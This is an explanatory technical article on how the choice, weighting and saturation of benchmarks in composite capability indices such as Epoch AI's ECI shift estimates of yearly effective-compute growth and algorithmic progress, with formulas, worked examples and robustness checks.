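# How the choice and weighting of benchmarks changes estimates of effective-compute growth in AI

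## What effective compute is and how an index is converted into it

Effective compute is a measure of progress in artificial intelligence. A model's effective compute is the training compute that a fixed reference recipe would need to match its performance. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer uses to produce a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a large model from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The recipe is everything else that goes into training: the network's architecture, the optimisation method, the data and how the developer filtered it.

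Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain of the training recipe. If a new recipe reaches the same results as the old one with a sixth of the operations, a model trained with it on 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, because the old recipe would have needed that much to match it. Researchers express growth in effective compute as a yearly multiple. This multiple affects forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability and how fast it would improve if AI systems took over AI research.

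To apply this definition, researchers need to establish that two models perform equally well, and they use benchmarks to do so. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Each benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. In Epoch AI's data, the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023 solves 92% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but only 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5, released in August 2025, solves 91% of the competition set at its high reasoning setting, and 27% of the much harder FrontierMath. By then, GSM8K was saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for the benchmark to separate them.

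A composite index avoids saturation by computing a single capability score for each model from its results on many benchmarks of different ages and difficulties. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the statistical method behind the ECI and uses the resulting scores to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls.

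### How the ECI puts models on one scale

The method assumes that one number can describe how capable a model is and that two numbers can describe a benchmark. It connects them with a single formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. The formula gives a score of 50% when C equals D, so a benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%. Scores approach 0% when C is far below D and 100% when C is far above it, so at either end of the curve a large difference in capability produces almost no difference in score.

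The slope α sets how steeply a benchmark's score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but different slopes: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

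Ho and colleagues estimated these parameters from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They used a least-squares routine to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores came closest to the real ones. A model tested only on old benchmarks can be compared with one tested only on new benchmarks if a third model has been tested on some of each, which is why they left out any model with three or fewer benchmark results. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version of the fit, which keeps the formula but gives a range of plausible values for each parameter. Neither version uses release dates or training compute, so any relation between capability and compute that appears afterwards is a finding about the scores rather than an assumption of the fit.

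The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every C and every D leaves the difference C − D unchanged, and doubling every C and every D while halving every α leaves the product α(C − D) unchanged. The predicted scores are the same in every case, so data cannot determine the zero or the unit, and researchers have to choose them. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts the GPT-4 of March 2023 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

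This makes a rate of improvement hard to interpret on its own. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the scale to Elo ratings in chess and warns that the absolute value of a slope in ECI points means nothing. Slopes can still be compared to see whether progress was faster in 2025 than in 2023. Expressing a gain in points as an equivalent increase in training compute gives it a meaningful unit.

### From index points to compute

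Ho and colleagues relate the capability of a model to its training compute F with a straight line:

C = k ln F + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The compute slope, k, is how much the index rises per unit of log compute when the recipe is fixed. The intercept, b, represents the recipe's quality. A better recipe raises b, so a model reaches the same C with less F.

The conversion starts with k. Plotting every available model against its compute and reading off the slope looks like the obvious way to get it, but newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so that slope credits compute with gains that belong to the recipe. Ho and colleagues therefore looked inside families of models that share a recipe and differ in size. They had enough data for three, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. They fitted a line within each family and averaged the slopes, which gave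 k = 0.168. On that figure, ten times the compute with nothing else changed buys about 0.39 units of capability. (The pooled plot of all models gives 0.22, higher, as one would expect from the bias.)

The next quantity is the time slope, g, which is how much the index rises per year among the best models. To estimate it, Ho and colleagues kept only the models that were the most capable yet at their release, and fitted a line to their scores against release date. The slope was 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gap of 0.55 units is about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

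Now hold the recipe fixed at some reference value of b and ask how much compute it would take to keep up with the frontier. Solving the straight line for F gives F = exp((C − b)/k). If C rises by g over a year, the required F is multiplied by

exp(g/k)

which is the implied growth rate, the yearly multiple of effective compute that the index implies. The arbitrary unit has dropped out, because stretching the scale multiplies g and k by the same factor. In the figures of Ho and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 lie 0.84 units apart, against 20 points on the public index, so one unit is worth roughly 24 points. The time slope becomes about 13 points a year and the compute slope about 4 points, and their ratio is the same as before. The zero point never mattered, since both quantities are slopes.

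It does matter that g and k come from the same fit and the same period of progress. In Epoch AI's analysis of data from September 2026, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models that led before them. The 14 cannot be divided by 0.168, because the conversion needs a compute slope in the same points, preferably measured on models of the same kind.

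### Total growth and the algorithmic part

With the central estimates, g/k is 0.55/0.168, or 3.27, and exp(3.27) is about 26. Frontier models in late 2025 were improving as fast as they would have if developers had kept the same training recipe and multiplied training compute by about 26 every year.

Ho and colleagues do not give that number. Their headline result is about 6 times a year, and it answers a narrower question. Developers really were buying more compute each year, and the total of 26 includes those purchases. The straight line shows how to take them out. Over a year,

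g = k × (rise in ln F) + (rise in b)

Dividing by k and exponentiating turns the sum into a product, so total growth equals growth in physical compute times growth in the efficiency of recipes. Ho and colleagues estimated the rise in b by computing b for each frontier model from its capability and known compute. They excluded distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because part of their capability comes from the compute used to train that model. The value of b rose 0.297 units a year, and exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so each year a developer needed about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

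The two results fit together reasonably well. Subtracting 0.297 from 0.55 leaves 0.253 units a year for physical compute, which implies that it grows about 4.5 times a year, or exp(0.253/0.168). Epoch AI separately estimates from actual training runs that compute for frontier language models has grown roughly 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The estimate is still 5 in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. This is only a rough check, since 0.55 and 0.297 come from somewhat different sets of models.

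From here on, "effective-compute growth" and "implied growth rate" mean the total, exp(g/k), and "algorithmic progress" means what remains after dividing out growth in physical compute. "Algorithmic progress" is the conventional name, but it is a little misleading because the remainder also includes every improvement in training data, and *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for most of the remainder. The choice of benchmarks doesn't affect the growth rate of physical compute, so if two indices imply different totals for the same frontier, their estimates of algorithmic progress differ by the same factor.

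k is the less reliable of the two inputs. The table shows the results for each family alone, and the last column is calculated from the formula with g fixed at 0.55.

| Family | k | Algorithmic progress per year, from Ho and colleagues | Implied total growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 21× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 16× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 98× |

Because the slope k is in the denominator of an exponent, lowering it by 40% raises the estimate from 16 to 98. After also allowing for statistical error within each model family, Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 times a year for algorithmic progress. They are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Each slope is estimated from only four models, which makes it noisy. In the later ECI data, for example, the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 scores 104.6, slightly below the 13-billion-parameter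 version at 105.6. None of these families consists of reasoning models, yet their average slope is used to estimate how much more compute would have improved frontier models, which have been reasoning models since late 2024.

The straight line also treats a better recipe as a parallel shift, worth the same multiple of compute at every scale, and no choice of k removes this assumption. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) drops it and defines the gain as a function f(C), where C is now an amount of compute: the new recipe with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with C. If f grows with scale, there is no single multiple to report. When the paper compared the Transformer, the architecture of modern language models, with the older LSTM, the gain was 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem but did not have the data to test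 for it at the frontier. An implied growth rate is therefore best read as a figure for the scales at which its k and g were measured.

### The benchmarks behind the two slopes

Both inputs to the formula exp(g/k) depend on benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted their capability scores to 38 benchmarks, and they think the set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Its domain mix, meaning the shares that come from mathematics, coding, agentic tasks (multi-step work with tools), knowledge, perception and so on, depended largely on which benchmarks Epoch AI had collected. They checked how the time slope changes when they remove benchmarks at random, but they did not check the compute slope.

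Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but they cannot show whether long-run growth differs between domains. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method rescales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. A comparison with a different index suggests that the choice of benchmarks may matter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with capability scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. It estimates algorithmic progress at about 60 times a year, ten times the central figure of Ho and colleagues. The benchmarks alone cannot explain the gap, because the paper also uses a different method, which follows the model that reaches each capability level with the least compute and uses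 no compute slope from model families. Isolating the effect of the benchmarks would require keeping the method the same and recalculating the 0.55 and the 0.168, which both came from one collection of benchmarks, with a different collection.

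## How weights, stated and hidden, set the implied growth rate

A different collection of benchmarks would change the time slope g and the compute slope k together, so its effect on exp(g/k) depends on how far each of them moves. An index with only two domains is enough to work this out. Suppose it combines a capability score for mathematics, C_A, with one for factual knowledge, C_B, and gives them weights of w and 1 − w:

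C = w C_A + (1 − w) C_B

Some index developers publish their weights. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indices for single fields, such as law or medicine, in which each capability's weight depends on how often it comes up in that field's real tasks. The ECI's weights result from its fitting procedure rather than being set by hand, and they change as models improve.

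### Two domains in one index

If mathematics scores rise by gA a year and knowledge scores by gB, the index rises by w gA + (1 − w) gB. The compute slopes combine in the same way. The logarithm of the implied growth rate is therefore

g/k = (w gA + (1 − w) gB) / (w kA + (1 − w) kB)

Now write rA = gA/kA for the log growth rate that mathematics would give alone, and rB = gB/kB for knowledge. Replacing gA with kA rA and gB with kB rB gives

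g/k = (w kA rA + (1 − w) kB rB) / (w kA + (1 − w) kB)

The combined rate is an average of rA and rB, with weights proportional to w kA and (1 − w) kB. As long as extra compute helps in both domains, it lies between rA and rB. If g/k is the same in both domains, rA equals rB and every mix gives the same rate, however different the two time slopes are.

In an invented example, mathematics has g = 1.0 and k = 0.25, which implies growth of exp(4), or about 55 times a year. Knowledge has g = 0.3 and k = 0.20, which implies exp(1.5), or about 4.5 times a year. The middle column of the table applies the formula to each mix. The right-hand column shows the easy mistake of updating g for each mix but leaving k at 0.20, the value for knowledge.

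| Weight on mathematics | Growth per year, k recalculated | Growth per year, k held at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5× | 4.5× |
| 0.25 | 9× | 11× |
| 0.5 | 18× | 26× |
| 0.75 | 32× | 62× |
| 1 | 55× | 148× |

With k held fixed, mathematics alone appears to imply growth of 148 times a year, nearly three times its true figure in this example. A fixed k does not reflect that, in the example, a given rise in the mathematics score represents less compute than the same rise in the knowledge score, because added compute raises the mathematics score more.

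A steeper time slope therefore does not by itself show faster growth in effective compute. If g for mathematics stays at 1.0 but its k rises to 0.8, its implied rate falls to exp(1.25), or 3.5 times a year. That is below the rate for knowledge, even though the mathematics score rises more than three times as fast, so adding mathematics to the index would lower the estimate. The break-even point is k = 0.67, where both domains imply 4.5 times a year and the weights make no difference. Predicting the effect of adding a domain requires knowing how its scores respond to compute, which a chart of scores against release dates does not show.

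The formula also assumes that the same models lead in both domains, which is often false. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the software engineering index, 164 to 167. Changing w can therefore change which models count as the frontier, and g then changes by a different amount than the formula predicts. The slopes may also change over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures.

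### What an equal weight means

The weight w has a definite effect only once the units of the two scales are fixed, and capability scales have no natural unit. Suppose someone doubles every score on the mathematics scale, so that its slopes become g = 2.0 and k = 0.5. Mathematics alone still implies growth of 55 times a year, because the doubling cancels in the ratio g/k. In an equal mix it does not cancel. The combined log rate becomes 2.3/0.7, and the implied growth rate rises from 18 to 27 times a year, although no model has changed and both weights are still one half.

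One way around this is to express each domain's score as the log compute that the reference recipe would need to match it. Both compute slopes are then 1 by construction, and the log growth rate is w rA + (1 − w) rB. In the example, equal weights give exp(2.75), or growth of about 16 times a year. This settles the units, but w still has to be chosen.

None of this trouble arises with a single benchmark, provided the reference family covers the scores in question. Imagine a family of models with one recipe that scores 30%, 50% and 70% at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A newer model, trained on 10^24 FLOP, scores 70%. Its effective compute is 10^25 FLOP, because it ties with the largest member of the family. Now replace every score with its square, its logarithm or its rank. The two models still tie, so the answer is still 10^25. In general, for any strictly increasing function h, h(x) = h(y)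 exactly when x = y, so no order-preserving rescaling can alter a match. (With only three reference models, a score of 60% needs some interpolation, and there the scale does matter slightly.)

When a newer model scores higher than every model in the family, its effective compute has to be extrapolated, and the estimate depends on which line is used. Suppose the newer model scores 90%. On the percentage scale, the family gains 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so the line reaches 90% at 10^26 FLOP. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the family's three scores are −0.85, 0 and 0.85, and the line through them reaches 90% at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. For a model that scores 99%, the two estimates are about 3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP, which differ by a factor of more than 900. Both lines fit the reference scores perfectly, so the fit gives no basis for choosing between them.

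Estimates based on the ECI depend heavily on such a line. In Epoch AI's data, each of the three Llama families that Ho and colleagues used for k spans only 14 or 15 index points, and the best of those models, Llama 3.1-405B, scores 129. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, about 45 points higher (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). If the line stays straight at roughly 4 points per unit of log compute, a model trained with the Llama recipe would need tens of thousands of times the compute of Llama 3.1-405B to match that score. Nobody has trained such a model near that scale, so no one can check whether the line stays straight.

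Ho and colleagues also tried an approach closer to direct matching. They sorted models into narrow bands of capability and, within each band, followed the successive models that reached it with less compute. This avoids a long extrapolation, and gave estimates of algorithmic progress from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. They consider it less reliable than their main method because so few models fall in each band. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Naively treating that one pair as a monthly trend would imply progress of 5^12, or about 244 million, times a year. Matching on a composite index also still depends on the weights, because they determine which models count as equally capable.

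### The same ranking with different spacing

Two indices can rank models almost identically and still imply different rates. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gives an example from a related problem, estimating how fast the price of AI services falls when quality is held constant. The estimate uses a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores, which depends on ten anchor benchmarks to link older models to newer ones. Six of these anchors behaved differently for older and newer models, possibly because test questions had leaked into training data.

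Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998). But the estimated yearly fall in log price shrank by 0.51 when Zhu used each model's single best capability estimate, and by 0.40 after a standard correction for measurement error. These changes are large, since the paper's estimates range from 0.34 to 0.89 a year. The part of the price fall that came from rising capability roughly halved. When Zhu instead spread each model's capability over a range of plausible values, the estimated yearly fall in log price shrank by only 0.17, with an interval that includes zero.

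Stretching the whole scale evenly would have had no effect, because a price index of this kind cancels the unit, as g/k does. The change must therefore have come from uneven spacing or from the error around it. Estimates of effective-compute growth can change in the same way. If a new set of benchmarks widens the gaps between recent frontier models but not the gaps within the Llama families, g rises and k stays the same, so the implied growth rate rises even though the models' ranking hasn't changed. Researchers often defend an index by showing that its ranking stays the same when the benchmarks change, but that evidence does little to support a growth rate.

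### The weights a fit creates

The ECI's original method, least squares, minimises the sum of squared gaps between predicted and observed scores. To see how much each benchmark counts, hold the difficulties and slopes fixed, which is also how Epoch AI still calculates its mathematics and software engineering indices. A benchmark's expected score is p = σ(α(C − D)). A small increase in C raises it by

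dp/dC = α p(1 − p)

Let C_b be the capability that benchmark b alone would suggest for a model. The gap between the observed and the predicted score is then approximately α p(1 − p)(C_b − C). Squaring the gaps, adding them up and minimising over C gives

C = Σ v_b C_b / Σ v_b, with v_b = (α_b p_b(1 − p_b))²

The fitted capability is a weighted average of the estimates each benchmark would give on its own, and v_b is the hidden weight, or pull, of benchmark b. The fit also includes a small term that keeps the estimates from becoming too large, but it makes little difference here.

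The product p(1 − p) is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25. At 94% it is 0.056, a little under a quarter of that, and squaring reduces the ratio to about a twentieth. So if the slopes are equal, a benchmark on which a model scores 94% has about a twentieth of the weight of one on which it scores 50%. The same is true of a benchmark on which it scores 6%.

A benchmark's pull also depends on the square of its slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 2.6 times as steep in Epoch AI's fit, so it has about seven times the pull of WeirdML for a model at 145.4. For a model at 160, the formula predicts scores of 96% on ARC-AGI and 76% on WeirdML, and WeirdML has more than twice the pull of ARC-AGI. Which of two benchmarks has more weight can therefore depend on the model, even within the same index.

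The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* uses error bars to show the same relation. Using Epoch AI's public code, it estimates that a score of 50% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest tier, would place a model at 161.6 on the ECI, give or take 0.75 points. A score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. Pull is inversely proportional to the square of the error, so it is about 28 times weaker at 95% than at 50%, which matches the formula above. The post also warns that its assumption of constant noise works badly near 0% and 100%, where real scores scatter less than in the middle. Least squares makes a similar assumption, so it discards too much of the information in very high and very low scores.

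### How the current ECI weights its benchmarks

Epoch AI dropped that assumption in November 2026, when it moved the index to a Bayesian model. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the reasons were better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The change also altered the hidden weights.

In the new model, the typical scatter of a score around its expected value is

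2σ_b √(p(1 − p))

where σ_b is the noise of benchmark b at a score of 50%. Scatter now shrinks towards both ends of the curve, which makes extreme scores more trustworthy than least squares allows. The usual rule for combining measurements is to weight each by its sensitivity squared divided by its noise squared. That gives

pull ≈ (α_b p(1 − p))² / (4σ_b² p(1 − p)) = α_b² p(1 − p) / (4σ_b²)

One factor of p(1 − p) has cancelled, so a benchmark at 94% now has nearly a quarter of the influence it had at 50%, instead of a twentieth. The approximation slightly understates this share, which is about 30% with the exact beta distribution that Epoch AI uses and σ_b at 0.1.

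Zhu's capability scale fits a straight line to the log-odds of each score and assumes constant noise in the log-odds. A benchmark therefore has the same influence at every score, even near saturation. The table compares the three weightings, with influence at a 50% score set to 1 and slope and noise held equal.

| Expected score | Least squares | Bayesian ECI (approximate) | Log-odds fit, as in Zhu |
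|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 94% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.002 | 0.04 | 1 |

All three methods use the same S-shaped curve to relate capability to scores. They differ only in their assumptions about noise, but at a score of 94% that difference is enough to change a benchmark's weight twentyfold.

Halving a benchmark's noise term, σ_b, quadruples its weight. Epoch AI describes the index as giving more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal. This is reasonable if σ_b reflects luck or sloppy measurement, but it also reflects real differences in what models are good at. On GeoBench, a multimodal benchmark, Ho and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models did better than their general capability predicted and several of Anthropic's Claude models did worse. A fit with one capability score per model treats such a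 pattern as noise, which tends to raise the benchmark's σ_b and reduce its weight. Benchmarks that agree with most of the others gain weight. If a collection contains many mathematics and reasoning tests, as Ho and colleagues suspect theirs does, the weighting partly favors benchmarks that agree with those tests.

Estimating noise separately for each benchmark can also go wrong when a benchmark has few scores. Zhu found that the estimated noise on such benchmarks collapsed towards zero, which gives them almost unlimited weight. Zhu therefore used a single noise level for all benchmarks. Epoch AI instead estimates a noise level for each benchmark but links them through a shared prior, which discourages extreme values.

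Perfect scores still cause a problem because the beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1. Epoch AI therefore replaces anything above 0.999 with 0.999 and anything below 0.001 with 0.001. In the beta formula, a score affects the capability estimate through its log-odds, which are 6.9 at 99.9% and 9.2 at 99.99%, so the evidence from a perfect score depends on the chosen cut-off. Tim H (2026) pointed this out within two weeks of the change, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Under least squares, the choice between 99.9% and 100% hardly mattered, because a benchmark with an expected score that high had almost no effect on the estimate.

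### How the mix drifts

A benchmark's pull depends on p, which rises as models improve, so the domain mix of a fitted index changes even if the list of benchmarks stays the same. An invented index might have one knowledge test of difficulty 125 and one mathematics test of difficulty 150, both with a slope of 0.15. Those difficulties are close to the ECI scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Under least squares, a model at 125 gets 99% of its capability estimate from the knowledge test. At 137.5 the two tests count equally, and at 150 the mathematics test has 99% of the pull. The change is smaller under the Bayesian weighting, where the dominant test's share at each end is 92%.

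The real index started to shift away from old question-answering tests some time ago. Epoch AI puts the useful life of a typical benchmark at one to three years. A saturated test has less influence in the fit, and once evaluators stop running it, it has no direct influence on new models' scores. In *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026) found eight older question-answering tests, including OpenBookQA and BoolQ, that evaluators had last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier. Most of those models already scored around 90%. In the Policy Lab's data, only 6% of the possible pairings of a test-taker and a benchmark have a score. The average test-taker has scores on about six benchmarks, so the mix for any one model depends heavily on which benchmarks it was run on.

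The same drift has now reached mathematics. GPT-5 had solved 27% of FrontierMath, and by September 2026 models had reached 94%, as Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). As the best model's score rises from 27% to 94%, FrontierMath's influence on that model's estimate falls by a factor of about 12 under least squares and about 3.5 under the Bayesian weighting. Tier 4 may soon saturate too. On the curve in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a model at 174, the level of Claude Fable 5.2, would score about 93% on it. The influence shifts to whichever benchmarks still have frontier models in the middle of their range, and Epoch AI's policy of looking for unsaturated benchmarks to add reinforces this shift.

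This matters for growth estimates because g and k come from different parts of the scale. k is estimated from Llama models that score between about 96 and 129, and g from frontier models, whose scores have risen from around 126 in early 2023 to 174. If knowledge tests mostly determine scores at the lower end and mathematics or agentic tests mostly determine them at the upper end, the two slopes reflect different mixes of benchmarks. With the invented slopes from earlier, dividing a g of 1.0 from mathematics by a k of 0.20 from knowledge would imply growth of 148 times a year. That is higher than the rate either domain implies on its own, so a combined rate is no longer guaranteed to lie between the two separate ones.

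The real mismatch must be smaller than in this extreme case, since many benchmarks have scores from both old and new models, but it is hard to know how much smaller. Epoch AI's staff acknowledged in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that they favour frontier models when choosing what to evaluate, so coverage of smaller models is patchier. Estimating k requires scores from those smaller models.

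Drift can also move the index directly. If w changes over time, the rate of change of C is

dC/dt = w gA + (1 − w) gB + (dw/dt)(C_A − C_B)

and the last term has nothing to do with improvement in either domain. For GPT-6 Astra, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, moving a fifth of the total weight from the first to the second would lower a combined score by 1.2 points. That is about a month's progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year, which is small, but errors of this sort need not average out when saturation pushes the weights steadily in one direction.

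Fixed stated weights cannot prevent the drift. Ho and colleagues note that users of their method can give more weight to benchmarks they trust or care about, but in a least-squares fit such a weight only multiplies the hidden one. Restoring a benchmark at 94% to the influence it had at 50% would take a multiplier of 20, and the same multiplier would make the benchmark dominate the fit for an older model that scores 50%. No fixed set of multipliers gives all models the same mix of benchmarks. A plain average of percentages with fixed weights has a milder form of the problem. A component at 94% rises only about a quarter as fast with capability as it did at 50%, so it contributes less to both g and k, and the other components come to dominate the ratio of the two.

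### Splitting one benchmark into two

The number of benchmarks in a domain is a weight too, and a surprisingly arbitrary one. Suppose someone divides a mathematics benchmark at random into two halves and enters them separately. Each half has about the same difficulty and slope as the original, and each model scores about the same on both. Where the sum of squared gaps had one term, it now has two nearly identical ones:

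(s₁ − p)² + (s₂ − p)² ≈ 2(s − p)²

The benchmark's influence on the fit has doubled, although its questions and answers are the same. Ho and colleagues list this as a known flaw of their approach. It occurs because the fit treats each benchmark score as one observation, whether the score summarises a few hundred questions or, as with the knowledge test MMLU, about 16,000.

In the invented two-domain index, equal weights implied growth of 18 times a year. Splitting the mathematics test in two raises the mathematics weight, w, to two thirds and the estimate to 27. Splitting the knowledge test instead lowers w to one third and the estimate to 12, less than half as much.

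The Bayesian fit only partly corrects for this by giving each half of a split benchmark less weight than the whole, because a half is noisier. A model's score can differ from its expected score because of luck in which questions the benchmark contains, with variance E, and because the model is unusually strong or weak at that kind of task, with variance U. Each half has a variance of U + 2E, so the pull of the two together is proportional to 2/(U + 2E), compared with 1/(U + E) for the original. Splitting would change nothing if luck were the only source of scatter, and would double the pull if there were no luck. On a benchmark of 500 questions, luck at a score of 50% amounts to about 2 percentage points, while Epoch AI's prior for total noise centres on 10. With those figures, splitting multiplies the pull by 1.9, because the fit counts a model's particular strength in mathematics, for example,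 as new evidence in each half.

Choices similar to splitting a benchmark are common, though few people would split one on purpose. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, for example, lists separate biology and chemistry tests, along with separate science subsets of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Repeated reports of the same score can have the same effect. Zhu's 4,605 scores cover only 3,796 distinct pairs of model and benchmark. The fit counts each score as a separate observation, so a benchmark gains weight when several sources report it.

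Ho and colleagues recommend using results on individual questions, so that the way people group questions into benchmarks would no longer matter. Few benchmarks publish such results. If they did, a domain's weight would depend on how many questions people had written for it, and a multiple-choice knowledge question takes far less work to write than a research-level mathematics problem or a realistic agentic task. Without a correction for this, a fit to individual questions could restore much of the weight that knowledge has lost to saturation.

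## Tests that drop or reweight benchmarks

No one knows how many benchmarks each domain should contribute, so the natural check on a growth estimate is to change the list and recalculate. Ho and colleagues did this for the time slope, which is the yearly rise in capability scores at the frontier. They dropped a random fraction of their benchmarks and refitted the scores, repeating this for 100 random selections. The median slope was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 when every benchmark was included, and the 95% range was 0.43 to 0.64.

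With k held at 0.168, that range implies that effective compute grows by a factor of about 13 to 45 a year, with a median of 25. Dividing by growth in physical compute, about 4.5 times a year, leaves algorithmic progress of roughly 3 to 10 times a year. Neither range appears in the paper. Both are calculated from its slopes and assume that k stays the same whichever benchmarks are dropped. Ho and colleagues did not refit k for each selection, so the true spread could be narrower or wider.

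A selection of benchmarks that only stretched the whole scale would leave the rate at 26 times a year. But the rate would be about 93 times a year if g rose to 0.64 while k fell by 16%, and about 9 times a year if g were 0.43 and k rose by 16%.

Dropping benchmarks may affect k more than g. k is estimated from only twelve Llama models, and a model can be included with as few as four benchmark scores, so losing two or three of them could change its estimated capability a lot. With g fixed, the three Llama families give estimates from 16 to 98 times a year, a wider range than the random selections produce with k fixed. The paper doesn't state what fraction of the benchmarks Ho and colleagues dropped. Dropping two of the 38 would hardly change the fit, but dropping 30 would leave many models with too few scores to estimate their capability.

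### The other checks in the appendix

Ho and colleagues also replaced WinoGrande, the benchmark that fixes the scale's zero and unit, with other benchmarks, and the estimated capabilities barely changed. This is reassuring about the fitting routine but has little bearing on growth, because the zero and the unit cancel in g/k. When they included models with fewer benchmark scores, the results were similar but had more outliers.

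They also replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It fitted the data about equally well, with an R² (the share of variation in scores that the fit explains) of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-shaped curve. The two curves space models differently near the top and bottom of a benchmark, so they could still give different growth rates, but the paper doesn't report a slope over time for the straight-line version.

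The choice of period made a larger difference. The main analysis starts in 2023 because earlier data are sparse. Adding about 100 earlier scores lowered the time slope to 0.42. Ho and colleagues also found a change of pace within the main period, in April 2024, but their procedure reported an acceleration 38% of the time on simulated data that had none. The last column of the table converts each slope with k fixed at 0.168, which the paper does not do.

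| Version of the estimate | Time slope, units per year (95% range) | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks, 2023 onwards | 0.55 (0.45–0.67) | 26× (15–54×) |
| 100 random selections of benchmarks | 0.54 (0.43–0.64) | 25× (13–45×) |
| Earlier data added | 0.42 (0.37–0.46) | 12× (9–15×) |
| Before April 2024 | 0.35 | 8× |
| After April 2024 | 0.69 | 60× |

The range from random selections of benchmarks is about as wide as the statistical uncertainty in the trend line. If the two were independent, combining them would give slopes of about 0.40 to 0.70, or growth of 11 to 65 times a year. Moving the start date changes the central estimate more than randomly dropping benchmarks does. Part of that effect may also come from the benchmarks, because only older benchmarks can measure the older models.

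### Benchmarks that developers report and benchmarks they don't

Developers may tune their models for the benchmarks they publicise, or publish only flattering scores, and either would inflate an index built on those benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which at least one frontier developer had reported a score with benchmarks on which none had. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks created in 2024 or later, which left nine in the reported set, and they picked the ten unreported ones with the most data. They then fitted capabilities separately on each set, and repeated this with different benchmarks as the shared anchor.

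Models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported set. The paper describes this as a sixth of a year's progress, which fits the faster slope of 0.69 units per year after April 2024. At the paper's central rate of 0.55 units per year, the gap is 0.22 years, or between two and three months. With k at 0.168, it corresponds to about a factor of two in compute.

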